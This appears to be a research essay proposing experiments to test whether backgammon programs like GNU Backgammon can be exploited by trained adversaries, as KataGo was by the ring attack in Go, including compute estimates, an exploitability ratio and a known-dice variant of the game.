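After KataGo appeared in 2019, many amateurs and professionals used it to study and practise. Wang and colleagues know of none who exploited these weaknesses before their own work in 2022. The ring attack was hard to discover, but people could easily win with it once they had seen it. Years of use by strong players are therefore weak evidence that a program has no such weakness.

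Backgammon programs have been in use for much longer, but nobody appears to have published an attack on one using the method that worked in Go. The lack of published attacks could explain much of the apparent difference between the games.

The history of human play gives some evidence about the size of any weakness. A strategy that won one point per game would be nearly three standard errors ahead after 50 games, so a player who found it would soon notice. An edge of 0.05 points per game could go unnoticed for thousands of games. Players are therefore less likely to have overlooked an easy strategy with a huge edge than a complicated one with a small edge. But they can only notice the edge if they try the strategy, and nobody had tried to exploit rings systematically in Go.

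Chess gives another reason not to attribute a program's resistance to exploitation entirely to dice. Wang and colleagues report that the method of Timbers and colleagues beat a strong Go program in 90 per cent of games without search and 65 per cent with 800 visits. In chess, the same group's exploiters failed against every later version of their program. Neither game has dice, so something else must affect how easily training finds an exploit. A failed attempt to exploit a backgammon program would therefore not by itself show that chance had protected it.

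### Test 1: an adversary for a frozen backgammon program

The first test would apply the Go method to the backgammon experiment outlined earlier, with GNU Backgammon at 0-ply as the fixed program. GNU Backgammon's choice for any position and roll is easy to calculate, so the adversary could predict it exactly.

The amount of computing required looks manageable. If the adversary needed as many games as PureTD, about 250 million, GNU Backgammon would have to choose about seven billion moves, at 28 decisions per game. That would take one processor thread about two days at 0-ply and about three years at 2-ply. With 32 threads, the 2-ply time would fall to about five weeks. These times exclude the adversary's own computing, which would add substantially more.

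To separate steering from ordinary strong play, one could calculate

R = (adversary's winnings per game) ÷ (program's errors per game in self-play)

A perfect player who met only the usual mix of positions would have an R of about 1. GNU Backgammon at 0-ply makes errors estimated at 133 mEq per game, and PureTD wins 85 mEq per game against it, so R is already at least 0.64. An adversary that won 300 mEq per game would have an R of about 2.3, and would have to be finding errors that the self-play estimate misses. It could do this by steering the game into unusual positions, or the estimate could be too low because eXtreme Gammon, which supplied it, makes the same errors.

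Wang's team also looked for a cycle in which the adversary beats the program, the program beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. An adversary that won heavily against GNU Backgammon but lost to a player weaker overall than the program would show the same pattern.

After a successful attack, the researchers should train the backgammon program on the adversary's games and then train a new adversary against the retrained program. The Go experiments showed that learning to beat one fixed adversary is much easier than becoming hard to exploit.

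### Test 2: backgammon with known dice

One could test what chance contributes by letting both players see rolls in advance. Before each game, the computer would generate a long list of dice rolls, and on each turn it would show both players the current roll and the next k rolls. At k = 0 this is ordinary backgammon. If the players can see the whole list, unforeseen rolls no longer disrupt their plans, and every position has a definite result under perfect play.

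A new list for each game would keep the training varied while removing the other two effects of dice. Using the same list in every game would remove most of the variety as well:

| Version | Varied rolls in training | Chance can interrupt a plan | Values average over future rolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New list each game, fully visible | Yes | No | No |
| Same visible list every game | No | No | No |

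For each version, researchers would train a program by self-play, freeze it, and train an adversary against it with a fixed budget. If chance protects the program, the adversary's R should rise as the players see more rolls. If R rises only when every game uses the same list, variety in training is the more likely explanation. If R is already high with ordinary dice, backgammon programs were never hard to exploit.

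Knowing the dice also makes the game harder to learn, because the network has to take the list into account. This is the main difficulty, since a program that plays badly is easier to beat for that reason alone. Measuring R instead of raw winnings helps, but the researchers should also compare programs with similar errors in self-play.

In a miniature game with three checkers a side and no doubling cube, a computer could calculate both the correct equities and a fixed program's exploitability, so no adversary would have to be trained. Each player's checkers can occupy the 24 points, the bar and the tray for borne-off checkers in 3,276 ways, which gives fewer than 11 million combinations for the two sides. Showing one future roll multiplies the number of positions by 21, to about 225 million, and showing two raises it to about 4.7 billion. However, three checkers cannot form a long prime or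 a true backgame, so the miniature would test the effect of averaging over dice but not the positions in which today's programs seem most vulnerable.
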